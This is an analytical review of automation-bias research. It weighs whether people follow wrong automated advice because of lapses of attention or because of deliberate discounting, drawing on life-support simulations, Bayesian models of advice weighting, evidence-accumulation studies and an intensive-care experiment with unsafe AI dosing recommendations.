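Comparing people who made an error with people who didn't can't settle this question, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A student who poorly understands the life-support system might not know which readings to open, and might have misread the skipped ones even if they had opened them. A tired student might open fewer readings and think less clearly about each one. In both cases, incomplete checks would be associated with errors even if opening another reading wouldn't have prevented them.

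Experiments that randomly assign people's experiences partly avoid this problem. When Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of their students an early wrong diagnosis, those students later checked more thoroughly and made fewer commission errors. Because assignment was random, we can reasonably conclude that the early failure caused both changes. It is less clear that the students made fewer errors because they checked more thoroughly.

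The two results come largely from different students. The researchers compared checking only in the long sessions, where the early failure made almost no difference to errors. In those sessions, two of the 22 students with an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with three of the 22 without one. Nearly all of the reduction in errors came from the short sessions, where none of the 22 students with an early failure followed it, compared with six of the 22 without one.

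The average scores also don't show how many checks were incomplete. Suppose every diagnosis required four readings. If students who cut a check short always skipped just one reading, the 92.0% average of students without an early failure would mean that 32% of their checks were incomplete, and the 97.4% average of the others would mean that about 10% were. If they skipped all four readings instead, only 8% and 2.6% would be incomplete. More thorough checking could prevent many errors in the first case, but in the second it could lower the error rate by little more than five percentage points.

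An early failure could also prevent errors by making people read each value more carefully, or by making them more willing to overrule the aid when a value looks wrong, regardless of how many readings they open. Students who had experienced the failure opened more readings but took no longer to decide on a diagnosis, so their diagnosis times don't help to separate these explanations. The training experiments have the same problem, because experiencing a failure can change what people believe as well as where they look.

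To isolate the effect of looking, researchers would have to change how much people look at the raw data without giving them a new reason to distrust the automation. In the life-support simulation, they could block a random half of the participants from accepting any diagnosis until they had opened all the necessary readings. Telling people to check would not be enough, since they may ignore the instruction, and Skitka's experiment on instructions didn't record where the students looked.

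A similar test is possible for omission errors. A display could occasionally flash a randomly chosen gauge, whether or not anything was wrong. Some unannounced faults would happen to coincide with a flash on the affected gauge. If people caught many more of these than of the other unannounced faults, that would be good evidence that they missed the others because they weren't looking.

If looking less is the main cause of errors, the two tests should show that few people follow a wrong diagnosis after opening every necessary reading, and that few miss a fault on a gauge they have just looked at. Any remaining errors would have to come from what people did with the information in front of them.

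## Errors made after looking at the right information

In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (1997), Duley, Westerman and colleagues tested whether people miss faults because they are looking elsewhere. When Parasuraman and colleagues first measured complacency, the automated gauges had their own area of the screen, so participants had to look away from the joystick tracking task to read them. Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task, so anyone following the moving target also had the pointers in front of them, but the complacency effect remained.

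Even with this layout, participants apparently failed to take in pointers that were in plain view, which suggests that the distance between the displays was not the whole problem. Such a failure is a lapse of covert attention, similar to what psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a "gorilla" walking through. Mumaw and Billman describe a cockpit equivalent in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. A pilot may check the flaps before take-off and fail to see that the setting is wrong, as happened in the Spanair 5022 accident.

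An overlaid display only ensures that the gauges are close to where people are looking. Someone concentrating on a moving target may see the pointers only in peripheral vision, where a slow drift is easy to miss. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that complacency comes only from looking at the wrong part of the screen, but it doesn't show that participants looked directly at a drifting pointer and failed to notice the drift. It also covers only omission errors, because the automation gave no advice that participants could check.

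Commission errors in the AutoCAMS life-support simulation are better suited to this question, because students have to click on a hidden reading to see it, and a click shows at least that they chose to look.

### Complete checks that missed a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they compared three versions of the diagnostic aid. Forty-two students used one of the three aids, and another 14 worked without one. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then misdiagnosed the next one. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

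Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 who had no aid identified the same fault correctly, so it wasn't unusually difficult to diagnose.

The students who made the error had not opened significantly fewer of the necessary readings than those who avoided it. Of the 18 who made it, 11 (61%) had opened every reading they needed, so incomplete checking could explain the error in only the other seven. In the experiment on missed alarms, by contrast, about 80% of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked it incompletely.

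While the aid was giving correct diagnoses, both groups of students spent about the same time on each reading. When the wrong diagnosis appeared, the students who caught it spent noticeably longer per reading than before, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace.

Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors, incomplete checking and discounting. Incomplete checking can't explain the 11 errors that followed complete checks. Manzey and colleagues argue that discounting is unlikely, because students who had noticed a contradiction should have slowed down to deal with it. They also doubt that the students misunderstood the readings, since all of them had passed a test on diagnosing faults and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. They conclude that the students kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

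The timing evidence is suggestive but weak. Students who noticed the contradiction probably took longer because they noticed it, since a student who sees an impossible value will stop to work out what is wrong. The time difference therefore confirms that one group noticed, but it gives little reason to think that slowing down would have helped the other.

The comparison also covers all 18 students who made the error, including the seven who had skipped a reading. Two or three of the other 11 might have slowed down, seen the contradiction and still followed the aid, and the group's average would not have changed much. The measure is also an average over every reading a student opened, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the one that mattered.

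One of the faults that can occur in the simulation is a defective sensor, which would easily explain an odd value. A student who trusted the aid could therefore have discounted such a value in a second.

Misunderstanding is harder to rule out than the students' test results suggest. In the first 40 minutes, before they had an aid, the three groups diagnosed between 81% and 86% of faults correctly. If their error rate was the same for the critical fault, six or seven of the 42 would have misdiagnosed it without any bad advice. Students who never had an aid made one error in 14, which gives a lower estimate of three.

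Some of these students could be among the 11 who opened every reading and still made the error. On the higher estimate, they could be the majority, but that is probably too pessimistic because checking a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding one from scratch. Using the aid doesn't seem to have weakened the students' skill, since they diagnosed faults about as accurately by hand afterward as they had at the start. But some had never been fully reliable at reading the system, and the attentional model explicitly excludes errors that people make because they don't know enough to check.

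Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't settle the matter. To learn more, they needed to ask students what they had seen.

### Asking students what the readings had shown

In the experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach and colleagues asked each student, when the simulation stopped after the final decision, which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The last question matters because similar faults often differ only in the relation between two readings, such as whether a flow is low for the current tank level.

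The students could not have anticipated the questions. The researchers had told them all to expect five half-hour blocks, but stopped the session after one block for half the students and after four for the rest.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every necessary reading, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both.

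The remaining student correctly reported all the contradictory information but had followed the aid anyway. When asked why, he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 11 errors, the researchers classed only his as discounting.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who checked everything and still made the error. If recall had nothing to do with the decision, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 experiments (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

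So failing to recall the readings is clearly associated with following wrong advice. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about how common each source of error is. The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals, calculated here from the published counts. Each interval contains the true rates reasonably compatible with the count, assuming the students are a random sample.

| Result | Count | Share | 95% interval |
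|---|---|---|---|
| Errors after an incomplete check | 6 of 11 | 55% | 23% to 83% |
| Errors after a complete check with failed recall | 4 of 11 | 36% | 11% to 69% |
| Errors made despite correct recall | 1 of 11 | 9% | 0.2% to 41% |
| Failed recall among fully checked errors | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| Failed recall among correct decisions | 4 of 77 | 5% | 1.4% to 12.8% |

If we count both incomplete checks and failed recall as lapses of attention, 10 of the 11 errors were attentional. Manzey and colleagues call this the "vast majority", and it is their main evidence for the claim that the 2010 model covers most automation bias. But with only 11 errors, the confidence interval runs from 59% to 99.8%, so the true share of errors that people make knowingly could be close to zero or as high as two in five.

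To estimate a share near one half to within ten percentage points, researchers would need many more errors, about 96 in total. At this experiment's overall error rate of 12.5%, that would take nearly 770 students, each trained for several hours. The error rate without the early wrong diagnosis was 20.4%, so a study that left it out would need fewer students, but still about 470.

The data are more informative about *d* in the formula for commission errors, which is how often people who have noticed a contradiction still follow the aid. Of the 74 students who recalled the readings correctly, 73 rejected the wrong diagnosis and one followed it. If all 74 had noticed the contradiction, *d* is about 1.4%, with an interval from almost zero to 7.3%. Of the eight students who did not recall the readings correctly, four followed the diagnosis.

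These two estimates fit the attentional account well. Discounting could account for a fairly large share of the few errors in this experiment and still be rare among people who had seen the evidence. However, the estimate of *d* applies only to trained students checking clear-cut readings, and it relies on questionnaire answers about what each student had noticed.

### What an early failure changed

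After the aid gave an early wrong diagnosis, students kept checking thoroughly even as their trust in it recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust.

That is true of the behaviour they measured. But if students can open a reading without taking it in, a steady record of clicks doesn't show that they stayed as attentive as they were just after the failure. They may have kept checking while their concentration faded along with their suspicion.

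The errors are only weak evidence of such a decline. Among the students with an early failure, none followed the final wrong diagnosis after a short session and two did after a long one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers don't say whether these two had skipped a reading, failed to take one in or discounted it, so we don't know which of these errors an early failure prevents.

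The time students spent on each reading could have provided a better test. Manzey and colleagues used this measure in the comparison of three aids but don't report it for this experiment. If students who experienced an early failure had gradually spent less time on each reading as their trust recovered, that would suggest their checks were becoming more superficial.

### Did they fail to see it, or remember it wrongly?

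The students answered the questionnaire after making their decision. A student who said the nitrogen flow was normal may never have registered the real value, or may have registered it and then misremembered it after accepting a diagnosis that implied a normal flow.

A study of pilots shows that this second possibility is realistic. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. They can't have misread these cues in the ordinary sense, because there was nothing to read. Apparently, believing there was a fire and knowing what a fire looks like on the instruments can be enough to produce the memory.

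The students' false memories follow the same pattern. All three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow remembered it as standard, which supported their decision because a standard flow is a sign of the fault that the aid had wrongly diagnosed. If they had paid no attention, we might expect more of them to say that they didn't know or to give some other wrong value. But agreement among only three students is weak evidence, and people who hadn't taken in the flow might well have guessed that it was normal.

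The large difference in recall between the two groups doesn't help decide between these explanations. Suppose all the students partly reconstructed the readings from the diagnosis they had settled on. Those who had accepted the aid's diagnosis would wrongly report a normal flow, while those who had rejected it would correctly report a low one. Only the second group would seem to have paid attention, even if both had initially seen the same value equally clearly.

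Noticing a contradiction also makes a reading easier to remember. The students who rejected the diagnosis had a reason to study the flow reading and think about what it meant, while the others may have seen it as one more routine value. This could explain some of the difference without reconstruction, but it would still mean that the students who made the error had not noticed the contradiction, which would support the attentional account.

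Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation. If students who had noticed the contradiction forgot the readings about 5% of the time, as those who rejected the diagnosis did, about one in 20 would have failed to recall them, not four in five. Still, failed recall doesn't prove that a person saw nothing. Four students rejected the diagnosis and then couldn't recall all the readings. They must have had some reason to reject it, and at least some of them had probably seen the contradiction.

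Two of the other cases don't fit the idea that people reshape their memories to justify a decision. The student who knowingly followed the wrong diagnosis had as much to justify as anyone, but he recalled the contradictory readings accurately. Another student could not recall how two readings were related, and forgetting this does not help justify a decision. Such reshaping therefore isn't inevitable, but we can't tell from these cases what happened to the other three students.

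The timing results from the earlier experiment offer some independent support for inattention. The program recorded them as the students worked, so they don't depend on memory. The students who made the error showed no sign of having stopped over a contradiction. But these results come from different students and are open to the objections already described. The strongest evidence would come from taking both measures in the same people and finding that those who later misremembered the flow had also passed over it quickly.

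Researchers could also question a random half of the students earlier, stopping the simulation just after they open the critical reading and before they accept or reject the diagnosis. They would question the other half after the decision, as before. If students reconstruct their memories to match their decisions, those asked earlier should usually report the true value. If they never took in the value, both groups should get it wrong about equally often.

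Mumaw and Billman describe a similar method for pilots, in which the evaluator briefly hides the display and asks for the current value of a flight parameter. They point out that questions asked only after a scenario has ended "add a memory component". But asking a student about the nitrogen flow earlier makes the student much more likely to think about it. The researchers could therefore use each student only once, and could not treat that student's later decision as typical.

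### What a record of gaze or clicks leaves out

Eye tracking has the same basic limitation as a log of clicks. Mumaw and Billman list several ways a pilot's attention can differ from the direction of gaze. A pilot may look at a display while thinking about an upcoming holiday or working out a complicated radio instruction. A pilot may also notice an altitude scale moving in peripheral vision without the eye tracker recording a look at it.

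Mind-wandering probably explains omission errors better than commission errors. Mumaw and Billman cite research by Casner and Schooler, who found that pilots' minds wandered while monitoring, but that pilots may suppress this when they expect a short, important period. An alarm followed by a diagnosis is such a period. A student who stops paying attention to the readings then is less likely to be daydreaming than hurrying, busy with other tasks or confident of what the readings will show.

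Gaze also reveals little about whether people understand what they see. Mumaw and Billman describe an experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which 20 pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747-400. During the cruise, the researchers put the autopilot into a mode that would prevent the aircraft from descending at the planned point. Only four pilots made sure it was in the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked directly at the indicator showing the wrong mode but took no action.

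Manzey and colleagues cite this experiment as another case of looking without seeing. But Mumaw, who took part in both the original research and the later review, leaves open the possibility that the pilots read the mode correctly without understanding what it would do. Many of them were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend, but we would expect that under either explanation. The remedies differ, because a pilot who doesn't know what the mode does needs teaching rather than a brighter indicator.

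The length of a look is also ambiguous. A short look may mean that someone barely processed a reading, but Mumaw and Billman report that it may also be a sign of expertise, since skilled pilots can read an instrument more quickly. This is less of a problem for the life-support experiment, where the two groups of students worked at about the same pace until the aid was wrong, but it would matter in any study that compared people with different levels of experience.

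A complete record of where someone looked is most useful for ruling out causes of an error. If a pilot never looked at an indicator and couldn't have read it peripherally, that probably explains the failure to act. If the pilot did look, possible causes include inattention, misreading, misunderstanding and a deliberate decision to trust the automation. In the electronic prescribing experiment, some prescribers also made errors after opening the reference information, and the record that they opened it doesn't rule out any of these causes.

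### Finding or inference?

The AutoCAMS experiments show that complete checking doesn't guarantee a correct decision. Some people opened every reading they needed and still followed wrong advice. Only a few people who did this were questioned afterward, and most of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown.

Manzey and colleagues inferred that the students withdrew their attention from the readings; neither experiment measured attention directly. They reached this explanation largely by ruling out others, so it is weaker if any of those remain plausible. Misunderstanding could still explain the errors of some students in the first experiment. In the second, the questionnaire makes deliberate discounting less likely, but only if the students remembered accurately.

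The researchers may also have ruled out one explanation too quickly. After the first experiment, they considered it unlikely that students had interpreted the readings in favour of the aid's diagnosis, because the readings unequivocally contradicted it. But in the second experiment, three students reported exactly the value that the wrong diagnosis implied. They may have seen the value they expected, even though the true value was clear to anyone without that expectation.

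Whether this would count as a failure of attention depends partly on how we define attention. Expectations guide attention, and Simons and Chabris's viewers missed what they weren't expecting. But a person can also concentrate hard on a display while looking only for confirmation of the aid's diagnosis. If the diagnosis shapes what people see in this way, lowering their workload or giving them more time may do little to help, and hiding the diagnosis until they have examined the readings themselves could work better.

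A direct test would vary how deeply people have to process the readings. The students in the simulation could be randomly split into three equal groups. The first would work as usual, the second would have to open every necessary reading before accepting a diagnosis, and the third would also have to type in the value of each one. Typing a value makes it much harder to look at it without taking it in. If the third group made far fewer errors than the second, that would be good evidence that students in the second group had looked at the decisive value without taking it in.

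The typed values would also record what students read before they made a decision, so the study would not have to rely on their memory. If the screen showed a low flow, a student who typed a normal one would have misread it. A student who typed the low value but still accepted the diagnosis must have either not understood what it meant or decided to follow the aid anyway. A short test at the end of the session on what each reading implies would help tell these two apart.

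## Errors made when the contradiction is noticed but outweighed

The driver who understands the no-entry sign and turns in anyway has taken in the relevant information, so any error lies in how much weight the driver gave the sign. The AutoCAMS experiments found only one clear case of such discounting, but the readings in those experiments plainly ruled out the aid's diagnosis. Raw data elsewhere are often harder to interpret, and someone who has examined them carefully may still have good reason to believe the aid.

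### When the aid deserves more weight

Suppose a situation has two equally likely answers, "fault" and "no fault". The aid is right 95% of the time, and the person's reading of the raw data is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the person misreads the data.

In 10,000 such decisions, the aid will be right and the person wrong about 1,425 times (95% × 15%). The person will be right and the aid wrong about 425 times (5% × 85%). They therefore disagree 1,850 times, and the aid is right in 77% of those disagreements. If *a* is the aid's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of the person's reading, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

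P(aid right | they disagree) = a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r]

Now suppose the raw data are so clear that the person reads them correctly 99.9% of the time. With the same aid, the formula gives only about a 2% chance that the aid is right when it disagrees with the person. The more accurate of the two is more likely to be right, so following the aid is a mistake here, though it was sensible when the raw data were unclear. The person may have paid equally close attention in both situations.

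Someone whose readings are right 85% of the time could raise their accuracy to 95% by always following the aid. They would also follow all 500 of its wrong recommendations, including the 425 that their own reading had correctly contradicted. In the earlier formula for commission errors, this person's *d* (the chance of following wrong advice despite noticing the contradiction) would be 1, so a high *d* doesn't by itself show poor judgment.

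People can do better than this if they know which of their readings are clear. Suppose a person's 85% average comes from reading 99% of easy cases and 71% of hard cases correctly, with half the cases easy and half hard. When the person and the aid disagree, the aid has a 16% chance of being right on an easy case and an 89% chance on a hard one. A person who overruled the aid only on easy cases would be right 97% of the time, which is better than either the person or the aid alone.

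The harm each mistake would do matters too. If the aid has a 77% chance of being right, the odds in its favour are about 3.4 to 1. If wrongly accepting its advice does more than 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the person should overrule the aid even though it is probably right.

The doctor's and the program's errors are often not independent, because a blurred image can mislead both. However, shared errors strengthen the case for following the more accurate source. If the aid and the person were both wrong in 3% of cases, instead of the 0.75% expected if their errors were independent, the aid would be right in 86% of their disagreements.

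*Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a model of advice-taking that separates two abilities which a simple error count combines. One is telling right advice from wrong, and the other is a general lean towards accepting or rejecting it. In the model, HR is the chance that a person takes correct advice when their own answer is wrong, and FAR is the chance that they take wrong advice when their own answer is right. FAR is close to *d*. In the notation used here, the person's final accuracy is:

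ra + r(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − r)a × HR

Suppose a person's own readings are 85% accurate and their aid is 95% accurate. They accept 80% of the corrections they need and resist 70% of the wrong advice that contradicts them. This seemingly good judgment gives them a final accuracy of 95.1%, almost the same as the 95% they would get by accepting all the aid's advice. Training people to resist wrong advice could easily make them less accurate if they also began to reject more of the right advice.

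In Skitka's flight experiment, following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was a mistake. According to Skitka, students without an aid responded correctly 97% of the time to the six events that the aid failed to announce. If students read the gauges with 97% accuracy and the aid's directives were 94% accurate, a directive that contradicted the gauges had about a 33% chance of being right. Students believed the directives were only about 82% accurate, and using that estimate instead lowers the chance to 12%. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the 3% of errors must have come from students who didn't notice the event in time, and a directive prompts people to look.

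A student who had read the gauges therefore had no good reason to follow the wrong directives, but students followed about 65% of them. Students who paid full attention and used good judgment would not have made these choices.

### Seeing a problem and waiting for the alarm

Discounting can also cause omission errors, which seemed the easier kind for an attentional account to explain. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that many errors labelled complacency come from deciding under uncertainty. They consider alerting tools, which highlight possible problems but leave the decision to the user, and describe three ways the absence of an alert can lead someone to miss a problem.

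The user may stop searching too early, which is the familiar lapse of attention. The user may also notice a suspicious sign but dismiss it because the tool didn't highlight it, even though the designers never meant the lack of a prompt to be reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues call this *explicit diagnostic misuse*. Or the user may gradually require a stronger sign before acting without a prompt, which they call a *raised diagnostic threshold*. Users may not realise that their standards have changed.

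An example with invented numbers shows why a raised threshold can be reasonable. Suppose an operator sees 1,000 ambiguous signs, of which 100 are real problems. The tool highlights 90 of the real problems and 180 of the 900 harmless signs. A highlighted sign then has a 33% chance of being a real problem, and an unhighlighted one has a 1.4% chance. An operator who thinks a 10% chance is worth acting on would act on every sign without the tool, but only on the 270 highlighted ones with it. Compared with working without the tool, they would avoid 720 false alarms but miss ten real problems.

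The operator saw all ten of those signs. If we counted errors alone, we would record ten omissions caused by automation and might recommend more vigilance, which would not have prevented any of them.

Alberdi and colleagues give another reason for a higher threshold. Many services can handle only a limited number of alarms. If a tool causes people to act on more signs, including harmless ones, they have to become stricter elsewhere to keep the total manageable. They may overcompensate. Even if they don't, they can catch more problems overall but miss some they would have caught unaided.

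People may rely on a tool they consider unreliable when a case is very uncertain and they have no better information. Alberdi and colleagues report evidence of this from their study of mammography. A tool can also cause errors without persuading anyone, because a more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, and dealing with them leaves less time to search for problems the tool missed.

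The 2010 model can accommodate some of these mechanisms. A user who searches less because of false prompts has still withdrawn attention from the raw data, although "complacency" is a misleading name for being too busy. A raised threshold is harder for the model to explain, because the user has found the relevant sign and considered it. Alberdi and colleagues don't estimate how often each mechanism occurs, and they say their list is incomplete. Their argument shows that some omission errors could be errors of judgment, but it gives no reason to think that most are.

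A popular remedy is to require users to record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's prompts, so that they have to search for themselves. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this extra step could add time pressure and make the search worse. It would also achieve little if a higher threshold was the main cause of missed problems.

### How advice changes the build-up of evidence

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much weight advice should get, but not to describe how people combine advice with what they see. *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021) studied this process with an *evidence-accumulation model*. In this type of model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the first answer whose evidence reaches a set threshold.

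The researchers used a version called the *linear ballistic accumulator*, in which evidence for each answer builds up at a constant rate during a decision. Each answer starts with a random amount of evidence, and its rate varies randomly from one decision to the next. The response time is the evidence still needed to reach the threshold divided by the rate, plus a short period for taking in the display and pressing the key. Researchers can fit the model to people's choices and response times together to estimate how fast evidence built up for each answer and how much people required.

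Advice could affect the rates in two ways. *Excitation* makes evidence for the recommended answer build up faster, and *inhibition* makes evidence for the other answer build up more slowly. The invented example below leaves out the random variation. Two aircraft are on course to come too close together, so "conflict" is the right answer. Each answer needs four units of evidence, and advice changes a rate by 0.8 units per second.

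| Situation | Time for "conflict" to reach threshold | Time for "no conflict" to reach threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Right advice, inhibition | 2.0 seconds | 20.0 seconds |
| Wrong advice, inhibition | 3.3 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Right advice, excitation | 1.4 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Wrong advice, excitation | 2.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

The right answer wins every race in the table, but wrong advice makes the race much closer, so the wrong answer will sometimes win when the rates vary randomly. Inhibition slows correct decisions when the advice is wrong and does not change their speed when the advice is right, while excitation speeds them up when the advice is right.

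Strickland and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Half of the decisions came with advice that was 90% reliable. The researchers warned participants that the aid was imperfect and that accepting wrong advice would reduce their bonus much more than rejecting correct advice.

Participants were right 89% of the time without the aid, 94% when its advice was right, and 73% when its advice was wrong. Their correct decisions took about two seconds both without the aid and with right advice, but almost half a second longer when they went against wrong advice. Inhibition produces this pattern, and in the fitted model inhibition was much stronger than excitation. The amount of evidence participants required hardly changed.

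Inhibition only holds back one of the competing answers, so the other still needs evidence from the display to reach the threshold. According to the model, participants who followed wrong advice had therefore usually taken in some information about the aircraft, rather than simply accepting the advice without looking.

In the model, advice can slow the accumulation of evidence for the right answer so much that the person settles on the wrong one before becoming aware of a conflict. This is closer to discounting than to incomplete checking, because the person has processed the raw data but given them too little weight. Even so, they might be unable to report afterwards that anything was wrong.

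Participants who gained more accuracy from correct advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). They seem to have differed mainly in how heavily they weighted the aid, and less in how well they could recognize its errors.

Whether participants gave the aid too much weight depends on whether we count accuracy or earnings. Their accuracy with the aid was about 92%, three percentage points better than without it. But the bonus formula deducted nine points for accepting wrong advice and one for rejecting right advice. Applied to their average accuracy, the formula gives about 3.11 Australian dollars per block of 600 aided decisions, compared with about 3.46 if they had ignored the aid and kept their unaided accuracy. They couldn't have worked out the best strategy, because the researchers had told them only that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was "substantially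 greater". Strickland and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even optimal use of an aid can involve following wrong advice.

The balance between the mechanisms depends on how accurate the aid is. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports an experiment with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Participants treated the less reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but they accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the more reliable one. Participants who did this more also trusted the aid more. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) say that people generally rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better.

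Giving more weight to a more reliable aid roughly follows the Bayesian advice to favor the more accurate source. It also means that the more reliable an aid is, the more easily its advice could trigger an answer with little help from the raw data. Someone who answers this way may be weighing the sources sensibly, but will look much like someone who has stopped paying attention.

### A preference for agreeing

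Advice could also affect a decision before any evidence has built up, by making one answer easier to reach. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in two online experiments with 46 people each. Participants looked at X-rays alongside advice on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was right about 65% of the time in one experiment and 60% in the other.

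Participants agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice in the first experiment, and with 84% and 22% in the second. In the fitted model, they needed less evidence to agree than to disagree. A small bias toward agreeing is reasonable when advice is right more often than not, and it doesn't require any loss of attention to the image.

One problem with this interpretation is that, in the first experiment, the estimated head start was large when the advice was wrong and small when it was right. Participants couldn't have known whether the advice was right before examining the X-ray, so they couldn't have set different head starts in advance. Strickland and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring their model to use the same thresholds for both types of aircraft pair. The high rate of agreement with wrong advice is a solid result, but it is less certain that a prior preference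 causes it.

van Maanen and colleagues also told participants that some of the advice came from AI and some from people. Participants needed slightly more evidence to reach a decision about AI advice, but evidence built up at the same rate for both sources. They were apparently a little more cautious with AI without processing the image any differently, which suggests that caution and attention can vary separately.

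### Doctors who looked longer at unsafe advice

The closest realistic test comes from a simulated intensive care ward at Imperial College London. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, as do Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Both papers report gaze data from 19 physicians, 13 of them men, under the same ethics approval, and each refers to the other as a companion paper, so their matching gaze results count as one finding.

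Thirty-eight physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with access to a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. They chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, before seeing an AI system's recommendations. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

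After seeing the advice, physicians could change their doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. That leaves about 13 unsafe recommendations that physicians would not have stopped, including about six on which they would not have asked for a senior colleague's opinion either.

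Incomplete checking probably does not explain most of these cases, because the physicians had already assessed the patient and committed to a dose, with no time pressure. They also looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 *fixations* (moments when the eyes hold still on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe, which suggests they noticed something unusual.

Eye tracking showed little sign that participants investigated further after unsafe advice. They didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more than after safe advice. The screen also displayed four explanations of the AI's reasoning, which drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. Nagendran and colleagues note that the sample was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The explanations were also identical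 in the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so reading them more closely might not have revealed the problem.

These averages combine physicians who would have stopped the unsafe advice with those who wouldn't, so we can't tell from them whether attention helped physicians stop it. The 19 physicians with gaze data saw 38 unsafe recommendations in total. At the overall rate, they would have let about six go ahead, too few to compare the two groups usefully. How much a physician looked was not clearly related to how far the AI's advice changed their dose. Only six of the 19 were senior, compared with 55% of the whole group, so the gaze results mainly describe junior doctors.

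The clearest cases in which a noticed contradiction was outweighed involved pressure from a person as well as a recommendation from an AI system. Each physician saw two cases with unsafe recommendations, and in one of them a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation then agreed to let it proceed. They had evidently seen a reason to object, but dropped their objection under social pressure, without any new evidence about the patient.

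It's less clear that the other physicians made errors of judgment. Doctors don't know the ideal doses for sepsis, and the physicians' own initial doses varied widely even with the same information. A doctor who is unsure of the right dose has more reason to defer to an AI system than a student whose flow meter gives a definite reading. The researchers tried to limit this problem by using extreme doses and having specialists review the cases, but whether a dose was unsafe was still a matter of expert judgment.

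### Measuring comprehension and weight separately

A defender of the attentional account can reply that a doctor may look at unsafe advice because a number is unusual, yet not work out what it would do to the patient. Blink rates in the same experiment lend this some support. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and physicians blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI screen and its explanations, compared with 12 while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. They may have concentrated less on the AI's output, although the displays also differed in size and in how much reading they required.

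More detailed gaze data alone won't settle this, and neither will measuring how well people tell right from wrong advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* calculates that ability separately from the tendency to agree, but someone who misunderstands the raw data and someone who never looks at them may both score poorly on it. A strong tendency to agree is also ambiguous, since it could come from a considered judgment about the aid or from accepting everything without checking.

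Evidence-accumulation models offer a more specific test. Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* that when the display stays the same, the rate at which evidence builds up measures how much attention a person gives the task. When people must divide their attention, the gap between the rates for the right and wrong answers usually shrinks.

In the aircraft example, the unaided gap is 1.0 unit per second. Inhibition of 0.8 widens it to 1.8 when the advice is right and narrows it to 0.2 when the advice is wrong, so the average stays at 1.0. If having an aid also made people pay less attention to the aircraft, the average would fall below 1.0. Researchers could use the change in the average to estimate lost attention, and the difference between the two gaps to estimate the weight given to the aid.

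Strickland and colleagues found no obvious loss of attention. When the advice was right, evidence for the correct answer built up slightly faster than without an aid, although excitation could have hidden a small loss. Their participants also had no other task, so adding a competing one would make the test more informative.

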